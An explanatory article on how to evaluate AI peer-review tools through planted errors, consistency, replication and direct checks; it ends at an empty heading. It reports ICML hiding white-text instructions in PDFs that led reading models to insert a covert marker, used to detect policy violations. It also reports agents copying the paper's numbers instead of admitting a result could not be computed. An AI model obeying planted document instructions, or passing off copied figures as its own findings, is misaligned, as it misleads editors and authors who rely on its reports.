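# How to judge automated peer reviewers: consistency, error-catching and agreement with later replication as measures in place of direct verification

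## What is an automated reviewer, and what would it mean for it to be right?

In peer review, independent experts read research before a journal or conference publishes it. An automated reviewer is an AI system that reads a research paper and produces criticisms, a score or both. Current ones run on large language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do.

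In human peer review, a journal editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers who work on related problems. Much of computer science is published at conferences, where a committee does the same for thousands of papers at once. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral scholars and junior professors do much of this work, nearly always without pay. A reviewer looks for errors and judges whether the result is important enough for the venue. The report also advises the editor, who makes the decision, and helps the authors revise. A report with forty small corrections may please an author but not help the editor decide whether to publish. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, describe the process as a sequence of reviews, rebuttals (the authors' replies), a meta-review that sums up the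 reports, a decision and a revised manuscript.

Peer review is under strain. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large annual meeting, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 edition, about twice as many as the year before. The organisers needed over 28,000 people to handle them. Peer review had well-known faults even before this increase. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list several, including low agreement between reviewers, missed major errors, long delays and resistance to unorthodox findings.

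### How developers build them

An automated reviewer usually takes a paper as a PDF file and produces something much like an ordinary referee's report. The reviewer agents studied in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) produce a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating.

The simplest design is a single prompt that gives a general-purpose model the paper and the venue's reviewing guidelines and asks for a review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, describes more elaborate designs. Some developers fine-tune a model by training it further on expert reviews, so that its output takes on the form and concerns of a specialist's report. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many reviews and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Multi-agent systems split the work between copies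 of a model with different roles. One of them, ScholarPeer, also searches the literature and checks the paper's claims. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which presents its own multi-agent system, names four others from 2024 and 2025, including one that belongs to the AI Scientist, a pipeline in which AI also does the research and writes the paper.

The system AAAI ran for its 2026 conference shows how far a design can move from a single prompt. As Biswas and colleagues describe it, software first converts the PDF into plain text with markup, and the model receives both versions. The model then assesses the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, each with access to the results of the earlier ones. It can run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages to test formulas or program snippets, and it can search the web for earlier work in the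 significance stage. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsubstantiated claims and conflicts with the paper, and rewrites it. Another automatic check flags problems such as a revealed author identity, and a person inspects whatever is flagged. The finished review has strengths, weaknesses and references but, by design, no score or recommendation.

The system works only from the paper and whatever its web search finds. It does not repeat laboratory work or collect new data, which limits the kinds of question it can settle.

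Designers also differ over who should read the output. At AAAI, the authors, human reviewers and senior committee members all saw it. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) sends its comments only to the authors, before they submit. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, 2026) presents it as a way to catch errors early and so reduce referees' workload, while leaving the decision to them. Journals are also trying tools that work alongside the reviewer. Springer Nature announced such a prototype in a press release of 26 October, *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026).

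### How widely people use them

King and Worthington call AAAI-26 the largest deployment of AI review to date. In the review round that ran from August to November 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce in total and cost under a dollar a paper. In January 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which returned feedback on about 4,500 papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) opened PAT in September 2026 to authors submitting for 2027, according to Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*.

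Unofficial use is harder to count. The best-known figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), an analysis by a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Its detector classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving some AI use. ICLR ran two detectors on its reviews and called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect".

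*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's detector classed 3.1% of human-written reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished only their grammar and flow. Correcting for this error would lower the 21% by only two or three percentage points, even if all the remaining ICLR reviewers had used a model for polishing. A larger problem is that a detector may class a review as fully AI-written when a person supplied the main points and a model wrote them out, although the judgement was human. So 21% is probably too high as an estimate of reviews with no human judgement in them, but nobody knows by how much.

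To catch reviewers using AI models, ICML hid instructions in the papers' PDFs instead of using a detector. The instructions, in white text, told any model that read the file to include a covert marker in its review. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use such models at all. Baumann and colleagues put the offending reviews at about 1% of the total. That share is a lower bound, because the method works only when a reviewer gives the file to a model and the model follows the hidden instructions.

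Surveys give higher figures because they count people who have used AI for any part of the job, including summarising a paper or tidying a draft. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported that 53% of reviewers use AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). IOP Publishing, which serves the physical sciences, found 32% in a survey the same year.

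### Four things to be right about

In an invented study, forty pupils sit a maths test. Twenty choose to go for a ten-minute walk beforehand and twenty choose to stay at their desks. The walkers average 74 marks out of 100 and the others 68. The authors conclude that a short walk before a test raises marks, and give the difference as 8 marks in their abstract.

The abstract gives the wrong result for 74 minus 68, which is 6. Anyone who has the paper can check this, and competent readers who do will agree.

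The information a reader needs to judge whether a study's method is sound is normally in the paper, provided the authors have reported what they did. Here, the pupils chose for themselves whether to walk, so the walkers may have been the better-prepared ones, who felt they could spare ten minutes. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the walk from differences that already existed. Seeing this takes some knowledge of how studies go wrong, and experts disagree on subtler points of method.

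Another question is whether the claim is true, and walks before tests actually raise marks. The claim is about pupils in general, and the paper offers evidence about it but doesn't settle it. A reviewer, human or machine, can at most estimate how likely the claim is, given the strength of the study and what else people know about exercise and concentration.

A result's importance depends on how large the effect is, what earlier work had already shown, what a school has to give up for a walk, and what the reader thinks schools are for. Part of the answer may become clear over the years as others build on the result or ignore it, but the rest is a value judgement that no later evidence will settle.

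Suppose that walks really do raise marks a little, though nobody has established it yet, and that two automated reviewers assess the paper. Tool A reports the subtraction error, does not mention the self-chosen groups, and recommends publication. It is right about the error and wrong about the method, and its acceptance of the claim is right only by luck. Tool B misses the subtraction error, objects to the self-chosen groups, and calls the claim false. Its objection to the method is correct, but its verdict on the claim is wrong, because a bad study of a true claim does not make the claim untrue. It should have reported that the study fails to establish the claim. Both tools might also dismiss the finding as trivial, but a head teacher who could add a walk to the timetable at no cost might reasonably disagree.

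A well-run study can also reach a false conclusion. Researchers commonly treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, about one in twenty well-run trials of a useless treatment will seem to show an effect. A reviewer who correctly finds nothing wrong with one of those trials, and so accepts its conclusion, has endorsed a false claim.

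The stages of the AAAI system address only some of these questions. Its correctness and evaluations stages cover slips and method, and its significance stage covers importance. No stage directly tests whether the claim is true, and it is hard to see how one could with a PDF as the main input.

People also want more from a review than correctness. An author may, for instance, find Tool B's report helpful despite its verdict. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort tests of automated reviewers into those that assess the quality of the whole review, those that check whether particular criticisms are correct, and those that measure effects on the people who receive the review. They find that no single set of reference data covers all three.

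### Terms for measuring it

*Ground truth* is the known right answer against which a tester can score a verdict. Arithmetic provides it for the slip in the abstract, but nobody knows at the time of review whether a new claim is true. Testers can also create ground truth by deliberately putting a mistake, called a *planted error*, into a paper, so that they know what there is to find.

An automated reviewer's correct and incorrect verdicts are easy to count when the tester already knows which papers have errors. Suppose a tester has 100 papers and knows that ten contain one serious error each and the other 90 are sound. The reviewer flags 26 papers as seriously flawed, and it names the actual error in each faulty paper it flags.

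| | Faulty papers | Sound papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that the tool reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, here 18 out of 90, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, here 8 out of 26, or about 31%. More than two in three flags are therefore wrong, but people often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate and would expect only one in five to be wrong.

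The reason is the *base rate*, meaning how common serious errors are among the papers under review. Here it is only 10%, and there are so many sound papers that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If the same tool reviewed 100 papers of which 50 were faulty, at the same two rates it would flag 40 faulty papers and 10 sound ones, and its precision would rise to 80%. Precision can also be measured over individual criticisms, or *review items*, instead of whole papers. A typical review contains many of these, and a tool may be right to flag a paper even if half of its criticisms are wrong.

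*Consistency* is how closely a tool's verdicts match when it reviews the same paper more than once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different reports and sometimes different scores. Measuring consistency doesn't require knowing the correct verdict.

Writers sometimes confuse reproduction with replication. A *reproduction* runs the original analysis again on the original data. Reproducing the walking study would mean recomputing the averages from the forty marks, which would give a difference of 6 marks where the abstract gives 8. A *replication* tests the original claim again on new data, which here means new pupils and another test. A reproduction can expose a mistake in the reported result, but it can't correct for the pupils having chosen their own groups. A replication provides evidence about whether the claim is true, but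 it can have the same flaw. If the new pupils also decide for themselves who walks, a second success shows little more than the first.

A *proxy measure* is something measurable that stands in for what people want to know but cannot observe. With automated reviewers, people want to know whether the tool judges new claims correctly. Detection rate, precision, consistency and agreement with later replications are proxy measures when people use them to answer that question. A measure's *validity* is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, a tool that finds every wrong subtraction in a test set has a perfect detection rate for wrong subtractions. How much people can infer from that rate about how the tool handles self-chosen groups, or claims that nobody has yet tested twice, depends on the measure's validity.

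## Why judge a reviewer by indirect measures instead of its verdicts on new claims?

The obvious way to find out whether an automated reviewer judges new claims correctly is to collect its verdicts on new claims and count how many are right. Nobody can do the counting, because nobody has the right answers yet. The argument for proxy measures starts from that difficulty:

1. To test a verdict, a tester needs a known answer to compare it with.
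2. A new claim has no known answer at the time of review.
3. Known answers, or something close to them, do exist for planted errors, for past errors that authors have acknowledged, for repeated runs on the same paper, and for claims that other researchers have already tried to replicate.
4. A tool that does well on these will also do well on new claims.
5. Therefore people should judge automated reviewers by how they do on these.

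A test needs a known answer, and new claims usually lack one. There are exceptions, since a computer can check a formal proof or rerun an author's code on the day a paper arrives.

The four entries in the list of known answers differ in quality. Testers can be certain that a planted error is there, but for an acknowledged error they rely on the author's word, which may be incomplete. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which presents a test set of acknowledged errors called SPOT, warns that the papers may contain other, unmarked errors and that an author's notice may not cover every result the mistake affects. A replication provides evidence about a claim but not certainty. Repeated runs don't provide an answer. If a tool accepts a claim in one run and rejects it in another, one of the verdicts is wrong, but the runs don't show which.

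It is also much easier to know that a paper has an error than to know that it has none. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and tested AI reviewers on both the altered and unaltered copies. When a reviewer objected to an unaltered copy, the researchers could not assume the objection was a false alarm, because the preprint might have real faults, so they had to use a panel of language models and some mechanical checks to decide.

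### Who makes the case

Different researchers have argued for different parts of this approach, and *Beyond Imitation* comes closest to a general programme. It criticises most evaluations for measuring how well a tool imitates human reviews, and proposes measuring error detection instead, because finding errors is a central and laborious part of a reviewer's job. Planted errors are useful for this because the tester can control how serious each one is and be fairly sure that the tool hasn't looked it up online. The paper still measures imitation, by reporting how closely its own system's scores match human ones.

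Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that paper quality "has no gold-standard label", so they use planted errors together with rough signs of quality such as citations and acceptance decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues leave novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments out of their tests, partly because these generally lack a clear ground truth. They also warn readers not to treat the results as a measure of overall review quality. In effect they accept the first three premises and make no general claim about the fourth.

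### The carry-over assumption

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Without it, a high score on planted errors shows only that the tool can find planted errors. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, asks developers to state the assumptions that link a measurable signal to the hidden quality they care about. For planted errors, the assumptions are that the test errors resemble real ones in kind and difficulty, that the tool knows the new paper's field about as well as it knows the field of the test papers, and that its method for finding errors would also work on a paper unlike any it has seen.

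A test must also measure the skill that people want. In the walking study, a planted error could show whether a tool detects the self-chosen groups, but not whether it can estimate well how likely it is that walks raise marks. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated evaluator's agreement with experts about one property of a text does not validate its judgements of another.

*Beyond Imitation* tested its own system, MLR, on two kinds of known error, which gives some evidence of how well error-catching carries over. MLR caught more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims. For papers that their authors had withdrawn because of serious errors, it raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice in 26% of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16%.

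Some of that fall has causes other than the difference between artificial and natural errors. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the developers had designed MLR for machine learning conferences, and some withdrawal notices were too vague to match against. But the planted errors were probably easier to catch. In an audit of 50, human raters found that 34% did not fit the sentences around them.

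MLR came first among the four systems on both tests, but its lead over the next best shrank from about fourfold on the planted errors to between 1.4 and 1.8 times on the withdrawn papers, depending on how strictly the judge matched errors. Either test would therefore have led a user to choose the same tool, but a user who relied on the planted errors and expected it to catch 70% of serious errors would have been badly misled. Rankings may carry over better than rates, though a single comparison of four systems can't establish that.

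Rankings do not always carry over between fields either. In astrophysics papers, Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, detected significantly more planted errors than the best single language model, but in machine learning papers the two were statistically indistinguishable. Much of this difference between fields came from errors in how a paper describes the work it cites. The single model, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 18% of these in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, while Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% and 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the models' better knowledge of the machine learning literature and to a larger share of errors there that general knowledge can expose, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. If they are right, a tool can score well by recognising familiar material,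 which would help it least with a claim on which there is little literature.

Google's PAT provides some evidence for carry-over. Jayaram reports that PAT found about 90% of 29 acknowledged errors in equations and proofs from the SPOT set. Authors submitting to ICML and to the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC) also ran it on their own unpublished manuscripts. In a survey, 35% of 733 respondents at ICML and 12% of 124 at STOC said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix.

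The people who knew these new papers best confirmed the errors, so PAT's ability to find faulty proofs seems to extend beyond the test set. How far it extends is unclear, because the respondents chose to answer and the conferences used an earlier underlying model than the test on acknowledged errors did. More importantly, nobody knows how many errors PAT missed in the new manuscripts, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 90%.

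### The same problem in medicine, psychology and software

Using a reviewer's performance on known errors to predict how well it will judge new claims is like validating a blood test for cancer. A laboratory first tries the test on people whose diagnosis is already settled, for instance by biopsy, and measures how many patients it detects and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. Doctors then use it on people whose condition is unknown. A well-known mistake is to compare patients with advanced tumours to healthy volunteers, which makes the test look better than it does in a clinic, where tumours are early and other illnesses cause similar symptoms. A contradiction planted in a paper's main claim may likewise be easier to catch than the errors in new papers.

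Doctors, though, often find out whether a test was right about a particular patient, because many patients later have a biopsy or fall ill. A replication could likewise check a reviewer's verdict on a research claim, but replications take time and most claims never get one.

Psychologists often have no such answer to check against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), now a classic, addresses this problem. One of its examples is the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that was first judged by how well it told groups of patients apart from "so-called normals", much as a blood test might be. Later researchers wanted to use its scores to describe people's personalities, and no diagnosis can show whether such a description is right.

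Cronbach and Meehl call an attribute of this kind a *construct*, something that people postulate and assume shows up in test performance. A test has *construct validity* if it really measures the construct. To check this, they work out what else should be true if it does. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and no single correlation settles which. It would support the anxiety reading if the scores also correlated with acquaintances' ratings of how tense a person is, and were higher in patients with anxiety than in other groups. Finding almost no relation to social class or career aims would count against ambition.

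The ability to judge new claims well is a construct in this sense. A single proxy measure provides little evidence of it, but several that agree provide more, provided testers have also ruled out the possibility that the scores reflect something irrelevant, such as polished prose.

Nguyen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether two measures agree. The first is the share of planted errors a tool detects. The second is how often it makes more objections to the poorly received paper in a pair than to the well-received one. The open-source system OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, had the best result on both, with 72% and 83%. But a single prompt to a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 80% on the pairs while catching only 31% of the planted errors, so the two cannot both be good measures of the same ability. Reception is probably the weaker measure, since citations and awards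 depend on much besides correctness, and the number of papers was small.

Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a measure can become more trusted than the judgement that first supported it. People originally trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands with heat. We now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. Tests of automated reviewers that were first accepted because they agreed with experts could likewise come to be trusted over experts. So far, though, these tests have nothing comparable to the melting points behind them, and there is no theory of what makes a good judge of new claims.

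Software testers know the difficulty as the *oracle problem*. An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. One response is *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes the input in a controlled way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, the sines of 37 and 143 degrees are equal, so a tester who doesn't know their value can still tell that a program has a fault if it gives different answers for the two.

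A program that returns zero for every angle passes that check. Tests that make controlled changes can expose a fault when the right answer is unknown, but passing them doesn't show that the output is right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as heuristics, which help people make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one.

Researchers have applied the method to peer review. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) distinguishes a directional test, where an edit should change the verdict in a particular direction, from an invariance test, where it should not change the verdict. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used both on 133 accepted papers. In some copies they broke the link between results and conclusions,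 for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. In others they made only surface changes, such as switching between American and British spelling. A good reviewer should become more critical when the logic is broken and ignore the surface changes. None of the tools they tested reacted significantly more to the broken logic than to the surface changes. Those tools ran on models that are now old, and OpenAIReview has since caught 68% of planted reasoning faults in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

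Dycke and Gurevych's advice on interpreting such results has held up better. They argue that a tool that ignores flawed logic under controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, but that a tool that passes may still do badly on them. On this view, proxy measures are better for ruling tools out than for certifying them. Their claim about tools that fail is a little too strong, because a tool may ignore a planted flaw that does no real harm. The study's annotators judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

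### Errors that no test contains

The most serious objection to judging reviewers indirectly is that a test can contain only errors that somebody has already thought of or found. The worst error in a new paper may be of a kind nobody has noticed yet, and a tool that ranks first on every test could still miss it.

How much this matters depends on how new such errors are. Suppose the walking study mentions that the pupils' route passed a wall display of worked maths problems. Probably no test set contains that exact fault, but it is an example of a familiar one, in which the groups differ in something besides the walk. To catch it, a tool would have to check for any such difference, not just for stock warning signs such as a missing mention of random assignment. Testers could get some evidence of whether a tool does this by keeping a whole category of error from the developers and planting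 it only in the final test. Other faults lie outside the paper, such as an instrument that nobody yet knows is unreliable in humid rooms. Planted errors would not prepare a tool for that, and no human referee would spot it from the text either.

The usual alternative is to have experts read the tool's reports on new papers and say whether they are right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. But experts also learned to review from past errors, and if an expert and the tool overlook the same flaw, the expert will rate the review as good. Ratings of individual criticisms can show which ones are correct, but they don't cover flaws that no reviewer raised.

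Experts overlook a great deal. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which journal reviewers found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Sixteen per cent of the reviewers found none. Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that people should compare AI tools with peer review as it actually performs, not with an ideal version of it. The experiment also shows why direct judgement does not avoid the carry-over problem. The researchers could measure what the reviewers missed only because they had planted the weaknesses themselves.

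This reply treats the two approaches as equal, but it doesn't show that scores on known errors carry over to new claims. It also leaves out that a blind spot can do more harm in an automated reviewer than in a human one. Human reviewers differ, so one may catch what another misses, while a conference that runs one tool on every paper repeats the same omissions thousands of times. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more closely than human reviews did. However, different models miss different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, six models together caught 83% of the planted errors, while the best single model caught 72%.

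Replication is the only proxy measure that can detect errors nobody has identified, because a claim can fail on new data even if nobody knows why. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that promotes transparent research, is building a benchmark in which AI systems assess published findings before the results of new tests are available. Teams of experts assess some of the same papers without knowing which ones other researchers will test. A tool that has only learned to spot familiar faults should do worse on this benchmark than its detection rate would suggest.

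## Which claims can a tool check directly?

Direct checking would make many proxy measures unnecessary. If an objection includes a calculation that anyone can repeat, the author and editor can settle it by redoing the calculation, and the tool's record on other papers hardly matters. The usefulness of direct checking depends on how much of a paper it can cover and how much interpretation each check needs before the calculation can be done.

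### Arithmetic

The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible when every answer is a whole number. For example, a paper might report a mean of 3.47 for 20 people who each answered a survey question with a whole number from 1 to 5. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.47. A related test, GRIMMER, applies the same logic to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread.

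The test doesn't show what went wrong. If one person skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give a mean that rounds to 3.47, and the only mistake would be the stated number of answers. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for detecting made-up data, warn that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude that anyone committed misconduct. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied the test to four papers about pizza from a Cornell University laboratory, explains that a mean with two decimal places can be impossible only if the sample is smaller than 100, so the test doesn't work on larger samples.

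The program statcheck does a similar job for significance tests. It recomputes the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, from the other numbers reported with it. One survey ran statcheck on some 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the papers, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers. Some journals now run statcheck during peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two psychology journals that did so with two similar journals that did not, across more than 7,000 articles, and linked the tool to a steep fall in inconsistent p-values. The journals chose to adopt it, so other changes in their practice may explain part of the fall.

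Language models extend such checks to numbers reported in ordinary prose. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) presents a program with 23 checks, including whether percentages add up to 100, whether totals match their parts and whether the abstract contradicts the body. It should catch the wrong subtraction in the walking study, but a model must first recognise that the 8 in the abstract refers to the difference between 74 and 68, and it can misread a paper with dozens of averages. The program also looks for causal claims that the study design does not support, which would cover the self-chosen groups. Calculation cannot settle whether a design supports a causal claim, so the model's answer is an opinion that people need to test as they would any other reviewer's.

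### Formulas and units

Suppose a physics paper states that an object dropped from rest falls a distance of ½*gt* in *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Acceleration is measured in metres per second squared, so multiplying it by seconds gives metres per second, a unit of speed. The formula therefore can't give a distance, and a program that tracks units will detect the error.

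If the formula were *gt*² instead, the units would be correct but the answer would be twice what it should be. Catching this error requires computer algebra software, which manipulates symbols by exact rules. The software can integrate the object's speed after *t* seconds, *gt*, to get the correct distance, ½*gt*². An automated reviewer that can run code, like the one at AAAI, can check each step of a derivation this way.

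Even the corrected formula is wrong for a feather, because it ignores air resistance. The algebra is sound, but the authors have applied it to the wrong object, and a reader can see this error only by knowing what the paper is about. A program may also reject a correct step. For example, replacing √(*x*²) with *x* is valid only if *x* is not negative. The program may reject this step because the authors stated that condition three pages earlier, or thought it too obvious to state.

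### Cited papers and registered plans

A tool can look up whether a cited work exists, which is nearly mechanical, and then read it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The second check is harder because it takes judgment and requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. If the walking study cites an experiment as showing that exercise improves concentration, but the experiment measured only reaction times in adults, some readers would call that a misquotation and others a fair paraphrase. Even Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers, caught only about half of the citation errors that its developers planted. An accurate citation of a false finding would also pass both checks.

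The same kind of comparison works for preregistrations, the plans that researchers file publicly before they collect or analyse their data. *Kurate* (2026), which presents a system for analysing many papers at once, cites growing evidence that most preregistrations go unchecked during peer review. It describes RegCheck, a tool that compares a plan with the published paper in a structured way.

A tool that compares papers with their preregistered plans would find many departures. The Institute for Replication, which organises large-scale checks of published research, had 67 teams examine 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 50 of the 67 teams examined preregistered work. Of those 50 teams, 42 found departures from the plan, and in 17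 of these 42 cases the paper disclosed none of them. A tool can establish that the plan changed, but an expert still has to judge whether it should have, because a departure can be an improvement.

### Rerunning the authors' code

When authors share their data and code, a tool can run the code and compare its output with the printed results. In the same project, the teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, largely because authors share the raw data and the scripts that clean it less often. Brodeur and colleagues also report coding errors in 43.3% of articles. In about a quarter of all articles, the teams found a problem serious enough that it could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

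AI agents, which use a language model to run commands and respond to the results, have become much better at reproducing published results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from 2024 in which teams without AI reproduced 94% of results and teams that left the work to ChatGPT reproduced 37%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right in 78.0% of the papers. The equivalent figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%, often because it could not repair missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers. Apart from ten tasks that nobody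 could complete because data or code were missing, the test included only results that had come out the same in three runs by hand, so the figures measure the agents' skill, not how much social science is reproducible.

Those ten impossible tasks matter most for peer review. Both agents correctly reported all ten as impossible when they had only the data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper itself, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it. An automated reviewer always has the paper, so a safer design would give the data and code to an agent that cannot see the results, then have an ordinary program compare its numbers with the paper's.

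A successful rerun also reproduces any mistakes in the code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper linking government debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower growth, which became central to debates about austerity. A graduate student's reanalysis found a spreadsheet error, selective exclusion of available data and an unconventional way of weighting countries and years. Correcting these weakened the result substantially. Recalculating the original spreadsheet would have given the original answer, so someone had to inspect its contents to find the problems. The spreadsheet error was a clear mistake, but economists can argue about the weighting.

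### Reanalysing the data

A tool can instead write its own analysis from the paper's description. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tried this on 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. Their agents received the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables, but not the paper, its results or the original code. In earlier versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85% to 91% of the time, and more than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the original study's margin of error. When an estimate was wrong, it was usually because the paper had not fully described its methods.

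Agents can reproduce many more of a paper's results when they have the original code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a preliminary report, gave two agents the same 16 psychology papers with and without that code. All 16 had passed the journal's own reproducibility check. The agents reproduced about 70% and 73% of the results with the code, and about 40% and 41% without it. An editor who saw only the figures for agents without the code might wrongly conclude that most of the results were unsound.

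The largest of these studies, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), covers 180 published studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 received a claim, the paper and a dataset, but not the original code, and ran the analysis five times. For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. For the other 169, the model reached the paper's conclusion 80% of the time, by majority vote over the runs, but its average effect size matched the original in only 24%.

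A reanalysis matched if its Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations of individual scores, was within 0.05 of the original. If marks in the walking study had a standard deviation of 12, the six-mark difference would be a *d* of 0.5, and a reanalysis would match if it found a difference between 5.4 and 6.6 marks. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share of matches rises to 50%. The strict figure is also low because the original data were unavailable for some studies, so the model analysed data from a replication instead. An accurate analysis of new data may well give a different number.

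Human analysts had already reanalysed some of the same studies in an earlier project. The results below cover the 82 studies where a comparison was possible, most of which had their original data.

| Agreement with the original paper | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

These figures do not show that the model is the better analyst. As Holtdirk and colleagues point out, the humans were free to choose any analysis they could defend, while the model's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human reanalysts' (0.11). Agreement with the paper is also a poor test of a reviewer. The claims were all taken from the papers' reported findings, so a tool that endorsed every published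 claim would score higher than both columns in the first row.

The cases that matter for peer review are the disagreements, which can come from an error by the authors, an error by the model, or a choice on which competent analysts differ. Removing the methods section from the paper barely changed the results: 24% of effect sizes still matched, and 22% matched when the model had only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model settles on one plausible way of testing the claim with the dataset, after which further detail about the methods has little influence. If so, the model is partly checking its own analysis instead of the authors'. That can still be useful, since a claim is stronger if it survives several reasonable analyses instead of one, but this evidence about the claim is much less certain than the result of a GRIM test. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking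 LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark, still in development, of how consistently and transparently agents handle such analytic choices.

### Asking an agent to replicate

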